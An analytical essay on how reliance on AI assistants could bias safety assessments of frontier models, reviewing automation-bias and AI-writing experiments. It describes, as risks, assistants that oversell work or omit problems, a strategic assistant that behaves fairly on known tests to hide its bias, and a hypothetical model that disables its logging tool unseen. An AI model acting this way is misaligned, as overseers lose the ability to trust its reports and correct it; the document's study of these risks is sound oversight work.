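Anthropic disclosed that assessors relied on AI assistants when assessing Opus 4.6. One objection is that scientists ordinarily depend on tools. *Of opaque oracles*, a reply to Koskinen in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, makes this case using AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It argues that scientists need compelling empirical evidence that such a system is reliable in the context where they use it, from researchers they can trust to have tested it properly, and that they don't also need to trust someone who understands how the system works internally.

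This is a good answer to objections to dependence as such, and it gives developers a standard to meet. Biologists can check a predicted protein structure against a laboratory measurement, but an assessor has no such measurement for checking an assistant's choice of transcripts. Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6 reports no comparable trial of the model as an assistant. Having the assistant grade its own trial would not fill the gap, because its own output would then serve as grounds for trusting it, a problem known as epistemic circularity.

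The evidence that reliance changes judgments comes mainly from studies of people other than developer staff. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI could not do well. Psychologists have also documented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss problems it doesn't flag.

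Assessors may be harder to mislead than consultants, since their job is to find out how models fail. Their expertise probably reduces the effect, especially when an assistant makes a claim that looks wrong. It protects them less when a transcript is missing or a kind of failure hasn't been tested, because they have nothing suspicious to look at.

The premise about direction has the least support. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. The essay is based on its author's own experience with these systems. An assistant with these habits might report that a set of tests was complete when some had not been run, and staff could then miss faults that those tests would have found.

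*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also argues that models with shared weights, data and training may produce more closely correlated work than human researchers do, which would make their mistakes less likely to cancel out. The argument concerns AI agents that carry out alignment research themselves, so it applies more fully to an assistant that designs and runs a whole evaluation than to one that fixes a script.

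People's own habits could also bias an assessment in the model's favour. An engineer who gets a surprisingly bad result will often look for a fault in the test, but may not question a good result. Goldman notes that interests can distort even sincere opinions, and cites research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also have sponsored studies of more promising drugs. Staff at an AI developer likewise have an interest in releasing the model.

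An assistant could also bias the assessment in the other direction. If told to look for problems, it may list many that are false alarms and make a safe model look worse than it is. The bias could even change direction between steps, with the assistant reporting too many faults in grading and too few in the write-up. Without a measurement of the net effect on assessors, the argument supports a warning that published risk judgments could be off, but not an estimate of how far.

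Reviewers can correct the result without finding every small choice if one of them approaches the question in a different way. METR did this in November, when it used unpublished data and disagreed with Anthropic about an early-warning threshold. Wherever reviewers examine raw results or run their own tests, the premise that checks fail is doubtful.

Such influence is more plausible where reviewers see only the finished write-up. A reviewer who knows the evidence only through the assistant's summary will agree almost as readily when the summary is wrong as when it is right. That makes the reviewer close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, so a second reviewer's approval adds little. Experience may not correct this. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence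 warrants. Each satisfactory use encourages more reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to reverse it.

### What hidden intent would add

All four premises can be true of an assistant with no hidden aims. Bowkis assumes that the AI agents are not scheming and still concludes that safety assessments could be "catastrophically misleading". A pattern of omissions has the same effect on an assessor whether it comes from a goal, training or how the engineer phrased the request.

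If the assistant intended to influence the assessor, the direction of its influence would be much less uncertain. The assistant could also choose where to act. Ten choices that each cut the odds by 9 per cent would lower the assessor's estimate from 20 to about 9 per cent, as much as the thirty smaller choices would, and the assistant could make all ten at steps that nobody reviews.

Developers can study this without settling whether models have intentions. Jones and Bergen define *strategic deception* as deceptive behaviour that is sensitive to specific rewards, incentives or instructions. That sensitivity affects how far assessors can rely on a test of the assistant. If its summaries are too lenient merely because of how it was trained, assessors can measure the bias on fifty old evaluations and correct for it in the next one. A strategic assistant might recognise the test and summarise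 those fifty fairly, so the assessors would find no bias to correct.

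## How seeing the AI's analysis first narrows the search

An assessor who reads an assistant's analysis before looking at the evidence can accept something false in it, which psychologists call an error of commission, or overlook a real problem that it leaves out, an error of omission. Automation bias includes both errors. In the invented honesty evaluation, the engineer would make an error of commission by agreeing with the grader model that a faked result was honest, and an error of omission by missing the deleted log file because it wasn't in the summary.

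Researchers can measure errors of commission fairly easily, by planting wrong advice and counting how many people take it. To measure errors of omission, they need to know everything there was to find. Most experiments therefore measure errors of commission, although omission is probably the bigger danger for an assessor working from a summary.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one meets, whatever its merit. Researchers often measure it as the weight a person gives to advice:

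weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an assessor thinks 7 per cent of a model's answers are dishonest, reads an assistant's figure of 3 per cent, and settles on 5. The assessor has given the assistant's figure a weight of (5 − 7) ÷ (3 − 7), or 0.5. Equal weighting is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the assessor's own estimate. People show a bias when they give bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice.

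*Confirmation bias* is the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. It can strengthen an anchor over time, because someone who starts from the assistant's answer may then look mainly for evidence that supports it.

Some of the experiments below tested professionals on work close to their own, and others tested crowdworkers or freelancers. None tested people who assess AI models for a developer.

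### Pathologists and programmers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI system that was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

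The AI's help made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In their final estimates, they weighted their own earlier judgment at 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44. They gave less weight to the AI's poor estimates, but could not disregard them.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side after seeing a correct AI estimate. The AI improved the experts' estimates on average but caused more threshold errors than it corrected. The same could happen to an assessor whose developer adds safeguards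 when a score crosses a threshold.

Under time pressure, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They didn't switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did switch, they ended up further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The 7 per cent figure is hard to apply to other settings. Its denominator is all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and this error could not occur, so the rate among cases with bad advice must be higher. But the experts never did a second round without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who look at a difficult image twice.

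An experiment with programmers comes closer to testing whether people search less widely. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, all with professional experience. The developers did a third of the reviews alone and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted fault and that the researchers passed off as the AI's work.

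Developers working alone found a median of 50 per cent of the planted faults. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also reported 50 per cent, but that review already contained 42 per cent on average, so they had added very little. They kept 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT had raised and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Across 24 reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review.

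Most of what ChatGPT flagged was valid, but these developers looked in the places its review had pointed out. They reported more minor issues than people working alone, found no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

The developers who received the complete list usually reported all the planted faults. A narrow search does little harm when the AI has already found the important faults, so the result with ChatGPT partly reflects the model the researchers used, a version of GPT-4 that is now far out of date. The programs were also short, at most 528 lines each.

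Developers may like seeing the AI's analysis first anyway. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, that compared a tool offering an AI review upfront with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the upfront review, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

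### Crowdworkers and freelancers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence of automation bias with AI. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure came with a statement that it was correct "according to the AI", but the researchers had written these suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

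All participants had to mark wrong figures, but half also had to type in the right ones, and this small extra task made them correct fewer errors. The Safety Report mentions that result but omits overall accuracy, which was 68 per cent for the group with the extra task and 66 per cent for the others. The group with the extra task also wrongly "corrected" fewer accurate figures. For a safety assessor, its results would still be worse overall, because a missed fault usually matters more than a false alarm.

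Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. A bonus for the top tenth of performers made no clear difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers but only 31 per cent of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Similarly, an assessor is more likely to notice a wrong total in an assistant's table than a grading criterion that the assistant misapplied. But every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one.

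*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is more directly about judging AI. It is a study in scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people can check AI models more capable than themselves. In its first experiment, 192 online participants answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could consult GPT-3.5, which answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. After consulting it, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, less often than if they had copied its answers. They moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

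Before the conversation, half the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on the questions where the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4, stated a new probability, did about 20 minutes of research online and then gave a final probability. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. When the AI was wrong, their research on average made them more confident in its wrong answer. This happened even in a later group that earned $15 for nearly every correct answer.

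Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument. Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are those where the easiest sources to find mislead everyone, whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. Ten more people did the research without any AI, but that is too few to show which explanation is right.

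Those ten got 73 per cent right on average, almost the same as the people with AI help, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points without the AI and 4 to 6 with it. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two did worse than 98 per cent of those freelancers. If this holds in larger groups, seeing an AI's answer can make people's judgments more alike without changing their average accuracy. A team of assessors would then lose some of the benefit of having several people look at the same evidence.

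Half the freelancers also received an AI-written list of points to research. The list didn't help them. Those who had it scored 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An assistant that recommends which transcripts to read gives much the same kind of help.

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments on answering questions, not on assessing AI models. In its first two studies, participants who worked alone suspended judgment at rates of 36% and 44%. Just having the option of asking an AI nearly eliminated suspended judgment, and putting money at stake did not restore it. AI advice also nearly doubled people's confidence.

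### Experts doing their own work

Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if a company's emissions figure is wrong, so they may be a poor guide to how safety staff behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines whether this explains why studies disagree about automation bias. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork site for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited experts but gave them tasks unlike their real work.

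Three studies tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias had also tested experts on such tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check the AI's recommendations properly.

The survey's figures need some care because its counts of five, two and three add up to ten, not nine, and its authors sorted the studies by hand without combining effect sizes. But the pattern is plausible, and it is a good reason not to apply results from crowdworkers directly to assessors. The pathologists fit the pattern fairly well, since they showed a real bias but the AI still helped them overall.

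Two other observations in the survey are less reassuring for assessors, who read long transcripts and have to predict how a model will behave after release. When searching through a lot of text or images, tired people tend to look only at what the AI has highlighted. People also rely on AI more when they have to predict something from incomplete data.

Experts can also become more careful when they know an AI was involved. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which software engineers reviewed code labelled as AI-written. They looked at that code for longer but reviewed it no more thoroughly. However, these engineers had all the code in front of them, unlike an assessor who has only a summary.

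### The competence shadow, step by step

Siddique has tried to put this narrowing into a formula for safety engineering, where an engineer might review an AI's list of hazards for a robot that looks after elderly people at home. Four mechanisms reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards that the AI missed, and for each one Siddique assumes what share of that ability remains.

*Scope framing* comes first, with a value of 0.8. The AI's categories influence what the engineer considers a hazard. A list drawn from general writing about robots may cover collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how a person with dementia reacts to a warning light. The engineer can easily add another kind of collision but is less likely to think of that reaction.

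The engineer must then divide their attention between checking the list and searching for what is missing. Checking has an end and makes visible progress, whereas an open search may turn up nothing. Siddique assumes that checking takes 70 per cent of the effort, which leaves 30 per cent for the search.

*Self-doubt* may lead an engineer who finds a hazard that isn't on the AI's list to drop it, wondering why a system with such wide knowledge didn't mention it. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of such findings.

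Managers who see an AI produce a draft in minutes may also shorten the schedule, for example by cutting the engineer's time for an analysis from 40 hours to 24.

Multiplying the first three values gives a = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. For a single reviewer the formula is:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × g × q_h

Here Q is the share of all safety issues that the final analysis contains. The AI alone finds a share q_AI, and a person working alone with enough time finds a share q_h. The variable a is the share of the person's ability that is left after framing, divided attention and self-doubt, and g is the share of the schedule that remains. The final analysis keeps everything the AI found and adds whatever the person finds among the rest, so the second term starts with 1 − q_AI.

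Siddique sets q_h = 0.85, q_AI = 0.65 and g = 0.6. The person then adds 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.03, to the AI's 0.65, so Q is about 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the same person working alone.

Without the four mechanisms, Q would be about 0.95. Framing lowers it to 0.89, and divided attention lowers it further to 0.72. Self-doubt and the shorter schedule each lower it by only about 0.02, because the person is already contributing little by then. Most of the predicted drop therefore depends on the assumption about how reviewers divide their time.

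### Four ways of dividing the work

Siddique compares this arrangement, in which the AI drafts and a person reviews, with three others. People and the AI can analyse the system separately, then combine their results. The AI can do only chores such as formatting and cross-references. Or a person can finish an analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps.

Siddique's scores for the arrangements aren't all based on the same conditions. The score for separate work is for three analysts, and only the arrangement where the AI drafts first has its time cut by 40 per cent. The last two columns of the table apply Siddique's formulas to a single analyst, first with the full schedule and then with the same cut in every arrangement.

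| Arrangement | Siddique's score | One analyst, full time | One analyst, 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, person reviews | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Person and AI work separately, then combine results | 0.88 (three analysts) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Person analyses, AI does chores | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Person analyses first, AI looks for gaps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Person works alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

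Reviewing the AI's draft is clearly the worst choice with the full schedule. With the shorter schedule, it is much better than working alone and about as good as letting the person go first. Its score changes little between the two schedules because most of it comes from the AI, which doesn't need the extra hours.

Whether AI help makes an analysis worse therefore depends on why time is short. Siddique argues that managers cut the schedule because the AI is fast. If so, it is fair to compare a rushed review of the AI's analysis with a person's unhurried analysis. But some deadlines would exist anyway. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to help assess Opus 4.6 because they were already short of time. For people in that position, the realistic alternative is a rushed analysis without AI help.

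### Checking the model

All these scores depend on values that nobody has measured in safety engineering. Siddique presents the values as illustrations and calls for experiments to replace them with measurements.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues allows a rough check of Siddique's assumption. The programmers found half the faults alone, ChatGPT's review contained 42 per cent, and the combined result was again half. Their schedule was no shorter, so g is 1, and the formula becomes 0.50 = 0.42 + 0.58 × a × 0.50. This makes a about 0.28, compared with Siddique's 0.168. The estimate is crude because it mixes an average with medians, and the faults that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. Still, it suggests that Siddique's assumption was pessimistic but not absurd.

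One of the paper's printed results is wrong. Siddique gives a condition for when reviewing an AI's draft is at least as good as working alone. It comes from setting Q equal to q_h and solving for q_AI:

q_AI = q_h × (1 − a × g) ÷ (1 − a × g × q_h)

With Siddique's values, a × g is 0.1008, so the break-even point is 0.85 × 0.8992 ÷ 0.9143, or about 0.84, but the paper prints 0.74. If the assistant found 74 per cent of the issues, the final analysis would include only about 76 per cent, well short of the 85 per cent that the person would have found alone. A break-even point of 0.74 would require a × g to be about 0.5, meaning that the reviewer kept half their ability instead of a tenth.

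The advantage of working separately is also smaller than it looks. For three analysts and an AI, Siddique's formula gives:

Q = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.879

The 0.12 stands for issues that everybody misses, and 0.35 is the share that the AI misses by itself. Without the AI, the 0.35 drops out and the three people score 0.878. The AI therefore adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, and nearly all of the result comes from having three people. Three people reviewing the AI's draft would score about 0.73, so it is fairer to compare 0.88 with 0.73 than with 0.68. Separation still helps a good deal under these assumptions.

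The formula for separate work is also the only one that deducts for issues everybody misses. As a result, one analyst with a separate AI scores 0.84, slightly less than the same analyst with no AI. That makes no sense as a prediction, so small differences between the arrangements shouldn't count for much.

Some of the assumptions lower the results. Siddique assumes that a person who spends 30 per cent of their effort on the search will find 30 per cent of what they otherwise would. But people usually find the obvious problems early, so they should find more than that. Siddique also makes reviewing look better than it is by assuming that people are as good at finding the issues the AI missed as at finding any others, and that reviewers never reject a correct finding by the AI.

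By the same formula, an AI above break-even improves the final analysis. If the AI found 95 per cent of the issues, the final analysis would find just over 95 per cent, and an assessor working alone would miss about three times as many as one who used the AI. In March 2026 Siddique thought that language models fell well short of the threshold for most safety analysis. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no developer has published a value of q_AI for the work of its own assessors. Measuring it would require cases in which all the faults were already known.

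### An assessor with 5,000 transcripts

The four mechanisms are easier to judge in another invented example, one closer to an assessor's work. An assessor has ten hours to review 5,000 transcripts of a new model at work. An AI assistant has read them all and written a summary that sorts the problems into six groups, such as "incomplete work" and "overconfident claims". In 20 of the transcripts, the model gave itself access to files it didn't need, and the summary doesn't mention this.

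The assistant might have left out the file access because of how the assessor worded the request. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models given a specific task omit safety signals they would otherwise report. An assistant asked to list failures of honesty may not mention the file access, even if it would have done so when asked for anything unusual. Based on earlier research on automation bias, the paper also predicts that a doctor would then fail to notice the missing finding.

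After seeing the six groups, the assessor expects those kinds of problem, an effect called scope framing. If they open one of the 20 transcripts, they may see the extra access as untidy setup and read on to find out whether the model finished the job.

Checking the summary then takes up most of the day. At four minutes per transcript, an assessor can read 150 in ten hours. If they spend seven of those hours on examples the assistant picked out, they can read only 45 others. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of the 20 falls from about 46 per cent with 150 transcripts to about 17 per cent with 45.

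An assessor who does notice the file access has one odd transcript and a summary of 5,000 with no mention of it. The assessor can reasonably treat the omission as some evidence that the problem is rare, but that evidence is weak if the assistant was never looking for the problem, and the assessor may not know whether it was. With other work waiting, they may leave the finding out of the report.

After a few reviews like this, a manager may decide that six hours is enough. The assessor would then have time for about 27 transcripts of their own choosing, and the chance of finding any of the 20 would fall to about 10 per cent. After including Siddique's values for framing and self-doubt, the chance that the file access reaches the report would be about 6 per cent, compared with up to 46 per cent without the summary and with the full ten hours.

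But the assessor could never have read all 5,000 transcripts, which would take more than 330 hours. If a person working alone would catch a rare fault 46 per cent of the time instead of 85, an assistant needs to catch only about 43 per cent of such faults for its summary to be worth having. A good assistant may well do better than that. The assessor would then find more faults overall with the summary than without it, but would still be much less likely to find the kinds that the assistant doesn't recognise.

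*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) describes other ways such a summary could mislead. The paper lists twelve forms of overreliance on AI agents that write and run software tests. The list can help staff decide what to check, but the paper contains no experiment, so it doesn't show how often these things happen. One form is trusting a summary of a test run without inspecting the failures and the tests that the agent skipped. If 300 of the 5,000 transcripts had failed to load, for example, a statement that the assistant found no sabotage would apply only to the other 4,700.

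Engineers can also accept the agent's choice of what to test. In Enoiu's example, one agent has another check how different inputs affect each other. The second agent reports no failures, but it has only tested simple cases. An engineer who reads the combined report sees no failures, even though nobody has adequately tested how the inputs interact.

An assessor can find this kind of gap by asking what the assistant covered. A fault that the assistant read but didn't recognise is harder to find, especially if the assistant is the assessed model, or a closely related one, and treats the faulty behaviour as normal.

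## How AI-assisted writing can shift the writer's opinion

An AI assistant can also influence an assessor's judgment during the write-up, even if the assessor has read every relevant transcript. If the assistant produces the first draft, the assessor starts from its wording, corrects it, and may end up holding the view the draft expresses.

The main experiments on this tested lay volunteers writing about social questions, with assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased.

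### The autocomplete experiments

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest, split into two groups, saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early language model, whenever they paused for a second or two, and could accept it word by word. A hidden instruction made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

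People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey the participants then answered without AI help, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The average shift in opinion was about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, which is small but not trivial for a task of about six minutes.

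Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Most people in both groups did not think the assistant had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not measure how much any one person's opinion had changed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later did both. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

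In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who saw autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing ended up almost half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who never accepted a suggestion.

In the second experiment, the team recorded 1,097 people's views weeks before each of them wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, and those without one did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions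 reasonable and balanced.

The effect has held up across several topics and three language models. But the same group of researchers produced these results and measured opinions only shortly after participants finished writing. A replication by another team, with a second survey a month later, would be more useful than a study of another topic.

### Why writing might change a view

One possible explanation is that people accept suggestions to save effort. That could explain what they wrote, but not by itself how they answered a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing people who wrote quickly with those who took longer. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the assistant shifted the posts of the fastest writers by 0.38 and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Saving effort probably explains part of the effect on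 the text, but participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves.

Writers may also infer their own opinion from what they have written, much as they would infer a colleague's. Or they may change their opinion to match the text because they are uncomfortable having written something they don't believe.

A third possibility is that the suggestions raise considerations the writer would not have thought of, which then come to mind easily when someone asks for the writer's opinion. If so, the act of writing might matter little.

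Williams-Ceci and colleagues partly tested this by having one group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, instead of using autocomplete. The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, so reading the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. But people may skim a list and pay closer attention to a suggestion that appears just as they are wondering what to write next, so the difference could come from attention rather than from the writing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

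*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people do while they write. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant, replaying each session on screen, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Many interviewees had begun asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another knew that the text had drifted from a neutral position and was comfortable with that because it could always be changed back.

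In the recorded sessions, the odds that a topic appeared in a person's post were about four times as high if the person had seen at least one suggestion on it. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this correlation must arise because an autocomplete tool continues what the writer has already started. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote without an assistant.

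How much an assessor is protected by rewriting an assistant's draft depends on how the draft shifts opinion. If people infer their views from the sentences they write, an assessor who rewrites the draft and reaches a different conclusion should be fairly safe. If the draft shifts opinion by supplying considerations, rewriting it will help much less, because the assessor will still be working from the points the assistant chose.

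### Whole drafts and edits

An assessor writing a system card is more likely to ask for a complete draft than to use autocomplete. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the use of complete drafts in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then received an AI-written version, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of these drafts, usually very lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time.

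Other volunteers then rated both versions without knowing how the writers had produced them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. In a follow-up study, warnings about such distortions did not lead writers to edit more. The experiment measured how writers came across and did not test whether their own opinions changed. Even if opinions don't change, this effect is a problem for a system card, because reviewers and the public would read more confidence into a finding than the assessor had.

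The distortion was about half as large when the AI received a complete paragraph to improve or rewrite as when it received only bullet points or a rating. An assessor who writes the paragraph first would probably get less distortion than one who gives the AI only notes, but still some.

An AI model asked only for light edits can still change what a text means. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. A small Claude model, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". The expert's comments may have encouraged larger changes than a request for grammar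 corrections alone would. An assessor would very likely notice the reversal but might well miss the lost "perhaps".

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 55 people could use an AI model however they liked to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had it write much of the text took a neutral position 69 per cent more often than people without AI, while those who only consulted it wrote essays much like the ones people wrote alone. Because the participants chose how heavily to use the model, the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

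AI assistants with no hidden instruction can still shift what people write, and not always in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays written with AI were more neutral, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI drafts made people's political views look more extreme. The difference may be due to the AI in the British study usually having the writer's position to work from. Neither result shows how AI would slant a draft about a model's safety.

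Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional researchers who reviewed papers for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers that had one review written by a person and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the work. Because each pair of reviews covered the same paper, differences between papers can't explain the gap. But the scores don't show that anyone's opinion changed. A reviewer may have used the model's score without forming an opinion, and lenient reviewers may be more inclined to delegate the review.

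### Three transcripts in 400

Suppose an assessor tests a new model on 400 long tasks and finds three concerning transcripts, in each of which the model turned off the tool that recorded its actions. The assessor asks an assistant for a two-sentence summary. The assistant could write:

> The model showed no concerning behaviour in 397 of 400 transcripts (99.25 per cent). In the other three, it turned off the logging tool and did not tell the user.

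It could also write:

> In three of 400 transcripts, the model turned off the logging tool and did not tell the user. It showed no concerning behaviour in the other 397 (99.25 per cent).

Both summaries are accurate and contain the same facts. An assessor who checks them against the data will find nothing to correct.

The natural next step is to compare the rate with another. The assessor looks up the previous model, which did the same thing in five of 400 transcripts, and writes: "This is a slight improvement on the previous model and does not change our overall assessment." Chance alone could easily produce a difference between three and five, but the sentence sounds reasonable.

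The second summary leads the assessor to ask why the model disabled logging. The assessor rereads the three transcripts and finds that the logging tool had been slowing the model down in all of them. Only 12 of the 400 tasks had slow logging. The next sentence in the system card becomes: "The model disabled logging in three of the 12 tasks where logging slowed its work, and we are testing this condition further." The rate is 0.75 per cent across all tasks but 25 per cent in those with slow logging, which seems to be the condition that matters.

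The order of two sentences affected what the assessor did next, and so affected the evidence behind the assessor's opinion. The severe version isn't always better. The three transcripts might have all reflected the same fault in the test, and an hour's investigation would then have produced only a footnote.

An experiment on search results supports part of this example. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) examined AI summaries of four publicly debated topics, some stressing benefits and others harms, and found that readers' views moved towards the summary they saw. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement had no such effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Those summaries took sides, however, whereas the two about the logging tool differ only in order.

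If nearly all of a system card's fifty summaries opened with the low rate, and independent writers would have varied their openings, that would count as influence without persuasion, though a single such summary may not.

### What developers say about drafting

Developers have disclosed little about whether they use AI models to draft system cards and risk reports. Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6 covers debugging, analysis and repairs, but not writing the system card.

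The company has said more about using models to review text. Before publishing the system card for Opus 4.7, it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to relevant internal discussions. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns, and printed the model's reply that the section was a fair summary. This is a useful check on whether a draft matches what staff had been saying to one another, but it can't show whether their opinions had already shifted while they worked with an assistant.

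Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic used Claude to write a legally required training data disclosure. This is an outsider's inference rather than an admission by the company, and the disclosure is not a safety assessment. Staff who use models for most of their code probably also use them for some of their prose, but it is unknown how much of any system card began as an assistant's draft.

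### From volunteers to assessors

Assessors should be harder to influence than the volunteers. The volunteers wrote about whether social media is good for society, which is partly a question of values, so they couldn't look up the answer. An assessor can go back to the transcripts, and a sentence that contradicts them is wrong. Colleagues who know the data will also read the draft. No one has told the assistant to take a side, whereas Jakesch and colleagues' hidden instruction made 86 per cent of the model's full sentences support the chosen view.

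Some assessors will also resist an assistant's wording. One trained writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed found that the suggestions almost never fit the direction of the piece, and typed fast to keep them from appearing. Two other participants read the first few suggestions carefully, then began accepting them before reaching the end of the sentence. An assessor who has forty paragraphs to approve by a deadline might do the same by the tenth paragraph.

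Having a prior opinion only partly protects a writer from being swayed. Many of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants must already have had views on the death penalty, yet the opinions of people with a biased assistant still shifted on average. Assessors often have weaker prior views, because they are judging a result they first saw the same week.

Colleagues who review only the draft may also be influenced by it. In another study by Röttger and colleagues, the AI-written paragraphs that most changed how a writer came across moved readers' opinions 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

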